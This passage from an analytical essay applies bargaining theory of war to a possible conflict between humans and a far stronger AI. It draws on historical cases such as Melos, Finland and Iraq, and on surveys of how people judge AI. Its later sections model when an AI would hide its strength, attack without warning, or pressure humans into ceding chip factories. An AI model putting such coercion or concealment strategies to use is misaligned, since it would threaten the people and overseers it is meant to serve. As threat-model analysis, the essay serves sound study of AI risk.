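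Fey and Ramsay find that neither habit overturns their result. Someone who ignores a worrying report ends up with a vaguer belief, but still considers the truth possible. The result fails when people rule out the truth. A country that is certain to lose can go to war out of optimism if it has ruled out that possibility and expects to win.

This describes the people Goldstein discusses who assume that AI is docile. Someone who has ruled out an AI winning a war can't treat its readiness to fight as evidence that it would win. They would have to explain its behaviour some other way, most naturally as a malfunction. Slantchev and Tarar describe a similar person, who is convinced of their own superiority and thinks the opponent is incapable of seeing it. This person learns nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight, and may even welcome a war as a way to teach it a lesson.

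Fey and Ramsay's theorem can also fail when the two sides start with different assumptions that don't come from having different information. Goldstein suggests that humans and AI might analyse evidence in very different ways, which could lead to this. Two of his three obstacles to agreement are therefore exceptions to the theorem, and Slantchev and Tarar base their reply to it on the third, bluffing.

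Psychologists and political scientists have long suspected that this kind of overconfidence is common. Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the best-known case for this view, attributes many wars to positive illusions, the tendency of healthy people to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Schub's finding that leaders without combat experience overstate their certainty most often is also worrying, since no leader has fought an AI.

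Goldstein's examples of sides that overestimated their chances are the Bay of Pigs invasion and possibly the American invasion of Iraq. The historical evidence is hard to interpret, though, because people who look for overconfidence mostly study crises that ended in war. They are less likely to notice overconfident leaders whose opponents gave in, or cautious leaders who kept the peace.

Leaders may also choose war while feeling pessimistic. Many accounts of 1914 emphasize the high hopes on each side, but Fey and Ramsay point to Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who wrote that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it could still come through one fairly well. He worried about Russia's growing strength, so his reasoning fits a commitment problem better than overconfidence.

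Theory doesn't yet show how much this kind of error adds to the risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström leave misperception out of their survey and mention that models that include it don't incorporate bargaining theory. The condition at the start of this section shows when an error of a given size leads to a fight, but not how large the error will be.

### How well people have judged AI so far

Evidence about how people judge AI comes mainly from tests, forecasts and surveys of what it can do, so it is only indirect evidence of how they would judge a conflict. Someone could be wrong about when AI will make a great scientific discovery but right about who would win a war, or the reverse. Still, people's beliefs about what AI can do are an obvious starting point for estimating p.

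Specialists are finding AI models' abilities harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an impression of AI's abilities that was accurate a year ago is now far too low.

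The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to determine the limit of its ability. METR has since added longer tasks.

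*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Observers therefore know AI's rate of improvement more precisely than its current capability, but to bargain they need to know its capability at the time of the dispute.

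A correct judgement of what AI can do may be out of date within months, as scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup but 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anyone who saw only Astra's standard score would have underestimated what it could do with better support.

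Experts have underestimated AI too. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

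Other forecasters have made similar corrections. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, was already known for predicting rapid progress. In November 2026, everyone who wrote its latest update said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Before that, even the writer who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

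People close to the technology may make the opposite mistake. Infobae reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Outsiders can't easily check the company's progress. Anthropic left most of the evidence METR had found most useful out of the published report, saying it could help other developers. Here a company holds the private information, but governments trying to estimate an AI's strength would face much the same problem.

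The public expects less from AI than the people who build it do. In August 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic, which also polled 1,334 of its own staff. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by then, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs. Public opinion can change fairly quickly, though, and in a September survey the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery was 44%.

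The two groups disagreed much less about the present than about the future. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought current AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, said AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

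These surveys don't show which group is right, and Anthropic's employees have an obvious interest in high expectations. But they do suggest how people could judge today's AI reasonably well and still badly misjudge their position in a dispute with a much stronger system a few years later, especially if they had thought such a system was impossible. Experience with AI may help a little. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. People with high expectations may also be more likely to use AI in the first place.

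There is evidence that many assessments overestimate AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, based on data about how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what it can do in real work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the original *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

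METR's own results show a similar pattern for tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a model that can match human experts at some tasks and fall well behind them at others. Its weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

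Whether people overrate or underrate AI therefore seems to depend on which tasks they generalize from. They can easily overrate it if they generalize from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and underrate it if they generalize from its failures at office work. A war would involve both kinds of task. Breaking into a computer network gives quick, clear signs of success, but predicting how frightened governments will react does not. Nobody knows which kind would matter more, so even someone who understood current AI very well could be far off about p.

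The public's worries suggest that Goldstein's view of AI as docile is far from universal. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports on a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted for Anthropic in late 2025. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. Rogue AI destroying civilization was the least common, but 27% still chose it. The survey doesn't show that these people would make concessions in a dispute, because someone can fear a powerful AI and still think that humans would defeat it.

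## Why weak states resist strong ones

People can refuse to give in even when they expect to lose. Weak states have often defied much stronger ones, sometimes suffering enormous losses, and these cases are the main historical evidence that a large gap in strength does not ensure a settlement. They also help separate information failures from other causes of hopeless resistance, because several of the weak states' motives had nothing to do with misjudging who would win.

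### How often the threats of strong states fail

Since the Second World War, no great power has started more crises with much weaker states than the United States. Haun (2015), in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, studied the 30 such crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force. It chose brute force in seven and tried coercion in the other 23. The weaker state resisted in about half of the coercion cases, and about half of those were resolved only by war.

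Threats alone failed in 13 of the 19 cases in which the United States tried them, a worse record than threats backed by limited attacks. The United States still achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises. But since the end of the Cold War, it has abandoned coercion for brute force in five of twelve cases, including Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

Other strong states have also had trouble getting weaker ones to comply. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a change, such as giving up land, and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4%. Threats from stronger states succeeded less often than threats from weaker ones.

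| Challenger's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Does not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Has no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Sechser warns that these simple comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis. They don't adjust for how much the challenger demanded, and they group states that slightly outspend their targets with states that outspend them a hundredfold. The nuclear result rests on only six successes. Beardsley and Asal, using different data, found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30%, which is still low.

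In Sechser's data, challengers that mobilized troops or held conspicuous exercises got full compliance half the time, but those that did neither got it only 12.5% of the time. Some targets may have doubted the threat until they saw preparations for war. The challengers that mobilized may also have cared more about winning.

Resistance also sometimes succeeds. According to Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the weaker side won nearly 30% of the wars between 1800 and 1998 in which its opponent was at least five times as powerful, and it won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. A fivefold advantage on that measure did not bring p close to 1.

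The political scientist Andrew Mack attributed victories by the weaker side to what each side had at stake. The weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so a tired public or rival leaders eventually make the stronger side stop. Arreguín-Toft gives more weight to strategy, partly because strong states can persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899. On either account, many weak states had a real chance of outlasting opponents they could not have destroyed.

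Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, compared several explanations of resistance using large datasets of militarized disputes and international crises. The explanations were that weak states doubt the threat, that guerrilla war could make an occupation do the strong state more harm than good, that states place a special value on sovereignty and territory, and that political institutions make it hard to concede. They found support for the explanations based on doubts about the threat and the special value of sovereignty. Evidence about the strong side's intentions might remove the doubts, but it would not change how much people value sovereignty.

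### Why stronger states ask for more

A high failure rate doesn't prove that the targets were mistaken. Strong states may fail more often because they demand more.

According to Haun, a state that expects to do well in a war will settle only if it gets a great deal. Likewise, in the bargaining model, an AI with p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01 will accept nothing below 0.98. But a heavy demand is likely to threaten the survival of the weak state or its government, and Haun doubts that any threat will persuade a government to agree to its own end while it can still resist. The Bosnian Serbs, for example, refused every peace plan between 1992 and 1995 that required them to give up territory. They conceded their western lands only after losing them in battle.

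Haun contrasts this with Syria, which invaded Jordan in 1970 and withdrew within days. Withdrawing did not endanger the Syrian state, while a wider war might have destroyed its air force. But Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, attributes the retreat to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, not to fear of American force. Such judgements matter a lot because the set has only 23 cases.

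Strong states also make some demands that they expect the target to refuse. Haun says they do this because they lose little by making a demand while their army is preparing to invade anyway, and because other countries expect a state to try diplomacy before it attacks. A refusal can then serve as a justification for war. Sechser keeps such threats in his data because their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

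Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a model with two disputes in a row to show why power can make refusals more common. Suppose that the AI and humans are evenly matched and that fighting would cost the AI 0.10. Fighting would cost humans 0.10 if they are determined and 0.40 if they are less determined, and the AI doesn't know which they are. In a single dispute, determined humans would concede up to 0.60 and less determined humans up to 0.90. The AI should demand 0.90 if it thinks humans are less than 60% likely to be determined.

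Suppose a second dispute follows, worth half as much as the first. If less determined humans accept the first demand, they reveal that they are less determined, and the AI will demand 0.90 again. If they fight, the AI takes them for determined humans and demands only 0.60. Fighting therefore improves their second settlement by 0.30 of a dispute worth half as much, or 0.15, so they now refuse any first demand above 0.75. They will fight over terms they would otherwise have accepted in order to get better terms later.

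An AI that lost nothing by fighting would take the gamble whenever it thought the chance that humans were determined was below 75%, instead of below 60%. A refusal does powerful states less harm, which is why Sechser expects their threats to fail more often. But this result leaves out the model's limit that no demand can exceed the whole stake. At p = 0.99, humans would give up the whole stake in both disputes whether or not they were determined, because 0.99 + 0.10 is more than 1, so seeming determined would gain them nothing. The link between power and failed threats may therefore hold among states but disappear when the advantage is overwhelming.

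### Melos, Finland and Iraq

In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the small island of Melos join its empire and pay tribute. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, the Athenian envoys offered to let the Melians keep their land. The Melians answered that they hoped for luck, the favour of the gods and help from Sparta, and that it would be cowardly to give up their freedom without trying everything. No help came, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves.

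The blog post *Thucydides Roundtable, Book IV* argues that the Melian leaders can't have been willing to accept the destruction of Melos for the sake of honour, and more likely did not find the threat credible. Thucydides' account is consistent with both pride and false hope. But he wrote the speeches himself, so they are weak evidence of what the Melians thought.

In autumn 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland move its border away from Leningrad, lease him a naval base and hand over islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Soviet Union was dozens of times stronger by the usual measures. *Finland Did Not Win*, an essay on the war, notes that Stalin offered twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. It also reports that the Finnish negotiator Paasikivi later portrayed the foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, as having convinced himself that Stalin was bluffing.

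Finland refused, and the Soviet army attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for. Sechser cites an estimate that 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Stalin had expected an easy victory, so both sides had misjudged the war.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses the same crisis to illustrate a different mistake, made by the strong side. A state that gives in to a challenger loses some of its reputation for standing firm, which can invite further demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return. Sechser argues that powerful challengers are especially likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, and so to offer too little.

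The Finns had good reason to fear what would follow a concession. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet threats that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. Finland fought, lost land and stayed independent. The comparison doesn't prove that fighting saved Finland, since the war in the rest of Europe also affected Stalin's choices, but it makes the refusal look less foolish. Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* notes that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also followed a failed campaign of threats and met much fiercer resistance than most people expected.

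Iraq defied the United States twice. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition demanded that it withdraw and began bombing in January 1991. By late February, Saddam Hussein had accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to leave. President George H. W. Bush insisted on 48 hours, which would have forced the Iraqis to abandon their heavy weapons. According to Haun, Saddam preferred a ground war with a slim chance of success because a humiliating retreat would have exposed his southern border and encouraged a revolt. Shia and Kurdish rebels did rise against him after the war.

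The White House feared that Iraq would comply, because a peaceful withdrawal would have spared the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, and left him free to threaten his neighbours again. Iraq might have withdrawn if it had estimated American strength accurately, but by then the United States preferred war to a withdrawal.

In March 2003, President George W. Bush demanded that Saddam Hussein and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that even before this ultimatum, Saddam had little reason to meet American demands about weapons if he expected Washington to remove him anyway. They quote his minister Tariq Aziz, who complained between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it complied.

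Saddam also seems to have doubted that the United States would keep fighting. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* examined both Iraqi crises and the 2011 crisis in Libya. According to Sechser, she found that Saddam and the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home". A leader who sees no safety in complying and thinks the enemy may soon lose interest has two reasons to hold out.

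### Five reasons for refusing

The motives in these cases fall into five groups, and only two of them are information failures on the weak side.

| Reason for resisting | Example | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating one's chance in battle | Melos counting on Sparta | Information failure on the weak side |
| Doubting that the strong side will pay the price of a war | Erkko in 1939, Saddam in 1991 and 2003 | Information failure on the weak side |
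| Seeing surrender as no better than defeat | The demand that Saddam leave Iraq | Neither |
| Fearing further demands later | Finland in 1939 | Commitment problem |
| Valuing resistance for itself | The Melians' refusal to be cowards | Neither |

When a weak state doubts a strong state's will to fight, that is an information failure only if the doubt is wrong. In 2011, President Obama announced that the United States would not send ground troops to Libya. Sechser concludes that Qaddafi judged American limits correctly, because Washington had made them all too clear. Qaddafi still lost, but to Libyan rebels with NATO air support.

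When surrender would be as bad as defeat, war can happen without either side being mistaken, because the strong side is demanding more than the weak side could gain by avoiding a fight. But if the strong side would have been merciful and the weak side fights because it expects a massacre, the war results from an information failure, since the weak side does not know its opponent's intentions.

Fear of later demands is a commitment problem because the strong state can't bind itself to stop making them. In Sechser's account, weak states resist because they hope to discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which the weak state expects further demands whatever it does. It gains nothing by giving in, so it holds on to what it has for as long as it can.

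The mistake described in *Goliath's Curse* is an information failure by the strong state, which does not know what the weak state knows about how a concession would affect the weak state's reputation.

### Which reasons would survive against an overwhelming AI

Suppose again that an AI has p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01, and that fighting would cost humans 0.3. Overconfidence about battle could still lead humans to fight, because they could underestimate p by more than the two sides' combined costs of 0.31. The other motives would change in different ways.

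**Doubts about the AI's will should fade.** A threat is worth carrying out only if p − c_A, the side's chance of winning minus its cost of war, is greater than q, its present share. Consider a great power with a 95% chance of winning a minor dispute in which it already has 20% of what it wants. If a war would cost it 0.80 of the stake, fighting is worth only 0.15, less than the 0.20 it already has, so the weak state is right to doubt the threat. Most weak states that held out because of such doubts were counting on costs such as casualties, a long occupation or trouble at home. The AI in the example would gain from a war whenever its present share was below 0.98.

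Sechser makes a similar point in his review of Chamberlain's book. He asks why anyone would doubt that the United States would use force if it had little to lose by doing so. He thinks her cases show that it had too much to lose for that doubt to disappear. Doubt about whether an AI would use force would fade only if people knew that the AI had little to lose, and did not judge it by earlier, more dependent systems.

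**The AI's ignorance of damage to human reputation would matter less.** At parity, if war would do 0.15 worth of damage to each side, humans concede up to 0.65. If conceding would also do 0.10 worth of damage to their reputation, they concede only up to 0.55. An AI that overlooked this damage would demand 0.65 and cause a war, even though it would have preferred 0.55 to fighting. It could compensate humans for up to 0.30 of reputational damage and still do no worse than by fighting.

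An overwhelming AI's ignorance would cause a war only if the damage to humans' reputation from giving in lay between 0.29 and 0.31. Below that range, humans would rather give up everything than fight, and above it, the AI would rather fight than compensate them for the damage. It is also hard to see whom humanity would be trying to impress. Finland could hope that fighting would discourage later demands, but people who had just lost a war to such an AI would have given it no reason to fear another.

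**People would probably trust the AI's promises less.** Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, because a state that could easily win another war has more reason to threaten one. They tested this in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatened to pressure American forces nearby. The survey varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or made further demands.

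On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 and lowered confidence in China's restraint by about 0.2. The first effect was larger, so overall, superiority made people less willing to resist. A record of restraint also made them about 13% less willing to resist.

That result supports the view that strength brings concessions, but it may not hold for extreme strength. Respondents rated the Chinese threat as about as likely as not to be carried out, so more power could still have made it much more convincing. Once a threat is already believable, according to Cebul and colleagues, more power might do little except make the promise less believable. An AI that was nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting would be in that position. The evidence for the theory is mixed. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, based on more than 124,000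 archival documents about American threats since 1970, calls theories of reputation and assurances into question.

Distrust alone would not give people a reason to fight. Suppose the AI demands 30% of the stake and promises to leave humans the rest. If humans believe the promise, they expect to keep 0.70. If they are sure the AI will come back for everything, conceding is worth only what they enjoy in the meantime, perhaps close to 0. War is worth 0.01 − 0.3, or −0.29, so they would concede in either case.

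The commitment problem leads to war when a concession would give the AI an overwhelming advantage. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.60 today, but control of the world's chip factories would raise it to 0.99. A war today is worth 0.40 − 0.3, or 0.10, to humans. Once they hand over the factories, the AI can leave them with 0. They should therefore refuse even a sincere offer of 70% of everything else, unless something would hold the AI to it later. An AI that already had an overwhelming advantage would not need their consent to get the factories, so the commitment problem is most dangerous while the AI is still gaining its advantage.

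Even at p = 0.99, people might still fear that surrender would be fatal. Strong states have usually wanted something from the people they threatened, as Athens wanted tribute from the Melians, and so had a reason to keep them alive. An AI that needed nothing from people would have less reason to do so, and one that feared they might build a rival would have some reason not to.

This fear has to be very strong to justify a hopeless war. Suppose the AI demands everything, which is worth 1 to humans, and a war would do them harm worth 0.3. They fear that surrender would bring the same harm. If they have a 1% chance of winning, fighting is better only if they think surrender is more than about 97% likely to bring that harm. With a 10% chance of winning, the threshold falls to about 67%. So as the AI gets stronger, people need to be more certain that it would harm them after surrender before resistance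 makes sense.

The fear that surrender would be fatal is more dangerous when people also overestimate their chance of winning. Humans who think surrender is safe will refuse to hand over everything only if they put that chance above 30%, but those who think surrender is 70% likely to be fatal will refuse if they put it above 9%. An overestimate that would otherwise be harmless could therefore start a war.

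Haun's cases add a complication, because leaders may be protecting their own positions. Saddam's fear of a revolt gave him a reason to fight that most Iraqis did not share. A government or company that expected to lose power under a settlement with an AI might likewise reject terms that most people would accept.

**People who value resistance for itself would still have the same reason to resist.** Allen and Fordham's finding about sovereignty suggests a weaker form of this motive that is probably more common. People who care enormously about independence have more at stake, so the same destruction is a smaller fraction of it. If that fraction falls from 0.3 to 0.03, they will refuse every deal the AI would accept as long as they put their own chance of winning above 5%, rather than above 32%.

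### Quiet surrenders and other missing cases

The historical record almost certainly makes weak states look more defiant than they are. When a weak state sees that it can't win and gives way before anyone makes a threat, researchers have no crisis to count. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes, the weak side gives way before any threat. The strong side makes an open threat in the other 20, and the weak side refuses 12 times. A researcher who counts only threats will find that 60% fail, although the weak side refused in only 12% of the disputes.

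Sechser designed his data partly to reduce this problem. He notes that the two datasets most researchers use, which Allen and Fordham also analysed, leave out encounters that never led to military action or a higher risk of war. They may therefore miss the most successful threats, which get immediate compliance. They also contain many incidents without any demand. Sechser could match only 124 of 1,881 militarized disputes and 117 of 435 crises with threats in his own collection. His collection includes demands that the target met at once, but only if the challenger stated them openly, so it leaves out cases where a small country adjusts its policy because it knows what a powerful neighbour wants.

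Sechser's data also leave out surprise attacks, because he only includes cases where one side made a demand. An AI might never make a demand if it expected the warning to help its opponents. The record of threats might still help predict how people would respond to a demand to surrender, but it would be a poor guide to how often such an AI would fight.

Weak states have also often been able to hope for help from a stronger ally, or have faced an enemy that had to prepare for other wars. The Melians hoped Sparta would help them, and Stalin worried that Britain, France or the United States would intervene on Finland's side. In a war with an AI, humanity as a whole would have no such ally, except perhaps another AI.

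The greatest difference is in how much the strong side stands to lose by fighting. The United States could defeat Iraq's army in weeks, but its leaders still worried about casualties, allies and the occupation that followed. No state in these studies was almost certain to win and also had almost nothing to lose by fighting, so the high failure rates come from cases in which defiance had a better chance of succeeding.

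## Whether a superior AI could show its strength and be believed

Humans who refuse to settle because they underestimate an AI might give in if it could convince them of its strength. Something similar happened at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862, during the American Civil War. About 1,200 Union soldiers refused to surrender to 2,000 Confederate cavalry and beat off an attack the next morning. They refused again when the Confederates said, truthfully, that a much larger army was nearby. That army soon arrived with about 24,000 men. The Union commander, John Wilder, said he would not surrender unless he knew for certain that he could not resist, and asked to see the enemy's forces. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

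*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) uses one case to show that commanders can sometimes prove their strength while giving up almost nothing. An AI might do the same if it benefited from doing so and people could trust what they saw.

### Why evenly matched rivals hide their strength

Proof of strength can help an opponent prepare. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) discusses China's entry into the Korean War in autumn 1950, when China wanted to keep American-led forces out of North Korea. Moving its army in openly might have deterred them, but American aircraft could then have destroyed the troops before they reached the front. China instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers in secretly. In late November, the American command thought there were at most about 70,000 and launched an offensive, which the Chinese defeated.

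In Slantchev's model, a strong side can make a large demand, which reveals its strength and leads the opponent to arm before fighting, or it can make the modest demand that a weak side would make. It sometimes makes the modest demand, accepting less from bargaining in order to have a chance of fighting an unprepared opponent. A side that doesn't show strength therefore isn't necessarily weak. Surprisingly, strong sides pretend to be weak less often when they would gain more from an unprepared opponent, because an opponent with that much to lose arms as a precaution.

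Secrecy can also arise between sides that start with nothing to hide. In Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (2008), two sides invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war. Lindsey notes that their model becomes peaceful if the two sides can reveal their capabilities perfectly. His own model does not always become peaceful under that condition, because a side that reveals its plan of attack loses the benefit of surprise.

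Suppose humans will refuse to settle without proof of the AI's strength, but with proof will concede the most they would give up to avoid a fight. An AI that keeps its secret and fights gets its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting, p − c_A. If disclosure lowers that chance to p′, the AI can settle for p′ plus the humans' cost of fighting, p′ + c_H, up to the whole stake. Secrecy is better for the AI when disclosure would lower its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. For example, suppose a secret plan raises the AI's chance from 0.50 to 0.70, revealing the plan cancels that gain, and fighting costs each side 0.05. The AI gets 0.65 by using the plan and 0.55 by revealing it.

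Lindsey finds that weak sides may also hide the truth and fight, hoping the opponent will prepare for the wrong attack. In 1756, Britain wrongly believed that France could invade across the English Channel, so it kept too many ships at home, and France took the Mediterranean island of Minorca. In this model, readiness to fight does not show strength, which would give humans another reason not to treat an AI's confidence as evidence of strength.

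### Advantages that survive disclosure

An AI that is almost certain to win loses little by proving its strength. Suppose disclosure lowers its chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.98, and humans would lose 0.15 by fighting. Humans should then concede everything, because their 0.02 chance of winning is worth less than that loss. Their concession is worth 1 to the AI, while a surprise attack is worth 0.98 after subtracting the 0.01 it would lose by fighting (c_A). Secrecy would be better only if disclosure lowered the AI's chance of winning below 0.83. An overwhelming advantage seems to remove the usual motive for hiding strength.

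But an AI's chance of winning could be 0.99 only because humans don't know how it would attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes capabilities that may stop working once an opponent knows about them. In the 1960s, the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines, but it lost this ability after a spy ring revealed it to the Soviets, and needed years to recover even part of it. Such a capability deters nobody while it is secret, but an opponent may dismiss a claim made without proof and develop countermeasures after a demonstration. Break-ins to computer networks are similar, since people can often fix a flaw once they have seen someone use it.

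How much an AI would lose by demonstrating one way to win depends on how many other ways it has. Suppose one AI has two independent ways to win, each with a 90% chance of working, and another has ten, each with a 40% chance. Their overall chances of winning are 99% and about 99.4%. If each gives up one way to prove its strength, the first AI's chance falls to 90%, while the second's falls only to about 99.0%.

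An AI could also show what it can do without showing how. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while misleading them about the technology. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

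Even a side with a huge advantage may prefer secrecy. In 1945, American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. According to Lindsey, they preferred using the bomb to invading, whether or not Japan knew about it. They still decided against a demonstration, partly because Japan might move American prisoners near likely targets or concentrate its fighters on intercepting the bombers.

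Humans could not safely treat an AI's silence about its strength as a sign of weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong and can prove it to an attacker. The AI always proves strength when it can, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. Humans might reason the same way about an AI that did not prove its own strength, but an AI whose advantage depended on surprise would also stay silent.

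### What a demonstration is worth to the AI

Even a safe demonstration may not be worth the trouble. Suppose that humans who understand the AI's strength will concede the whole stake. A concession is then worth 1 to the AI and a fight is worth p − c_A, so it gains 1 − p + c_A from each war it avoids. If a demonstration lowers the risk of war by r, the AI should make it only if its cost, d, satisfies

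d < r(1 − p + c_A).

With r = 0.4, p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01, the most the AI should spend is 0.008 of the stake. At parity, with costs of 0.15 on each side, a settlement could be worth 0.30 more to the AI than a fight, so the same reduction in risk would be worth 0.12, which is 15 times as much. So the cheaper victory is, the less an AI gains by persuading people that it would win. (This calculation is an extension of Fearon's model and not a published result.)

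An AI that demonstrates its strength loses any advantage that the demonstration gives away. Suppose the two AI systems with hidden methods each face a 50% risk of war, which a demonstration would reduce to 10%, and c_A is 0.01. A demonstration would lower the average for the AI with two methods from 0.990 to 0.989, so that AI should stay silent. It would raise the average for the AI with ten methods from 0.992 to 0.998, so that AI should make the demonstration.

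An AI that cared about human lives, or wanted to keep factories and power stations intact, would value persuasion more. If the deaths and damage raised its total loss from fighting to 0.20, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.084 for the same demonstration.

Humans have more to gain from proof of an overwhelming AI's strength than the AI does. If they would lose 0.3 by fighting, lowering the probability of war by 0.4 is worth about 0.12 to them, so they would have good reason to pay for a test that revealed the AI's strength. But people who are confident of winning may see no need for one.

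Humans may also misread a demonstration. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The third gives humans a reason to suspect that an AI making a show of force is weaker than it looks.

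### Whether cheap force makes threats less convincing

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* argues that a threat conveys little if making it and carrying it out require almost no sacrifice. Since the Cold War, drones, contractors and allied troops have let the United States use force with less sacrifice. Its threats therefore no longer show that it would accept the sacrifices of a long war, and weak states gamble that it will lose interest. In Chamberlain's data, American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards.

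Sechser replies that these figures come from only 19 cases, 11 during the Cold War and eight after it, and that the difference is not statistically significant. He also questions three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, the United States supposedly made a secret nuclear threat to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that it ever reached the Chinese government.
- In 1970, the American naval deployment during Syria's invasion of Jordan was meant to keep the Soviet Union out, and Syria retreated for other reasons.
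- In 1972, American bombing led North Vietnam to sign an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

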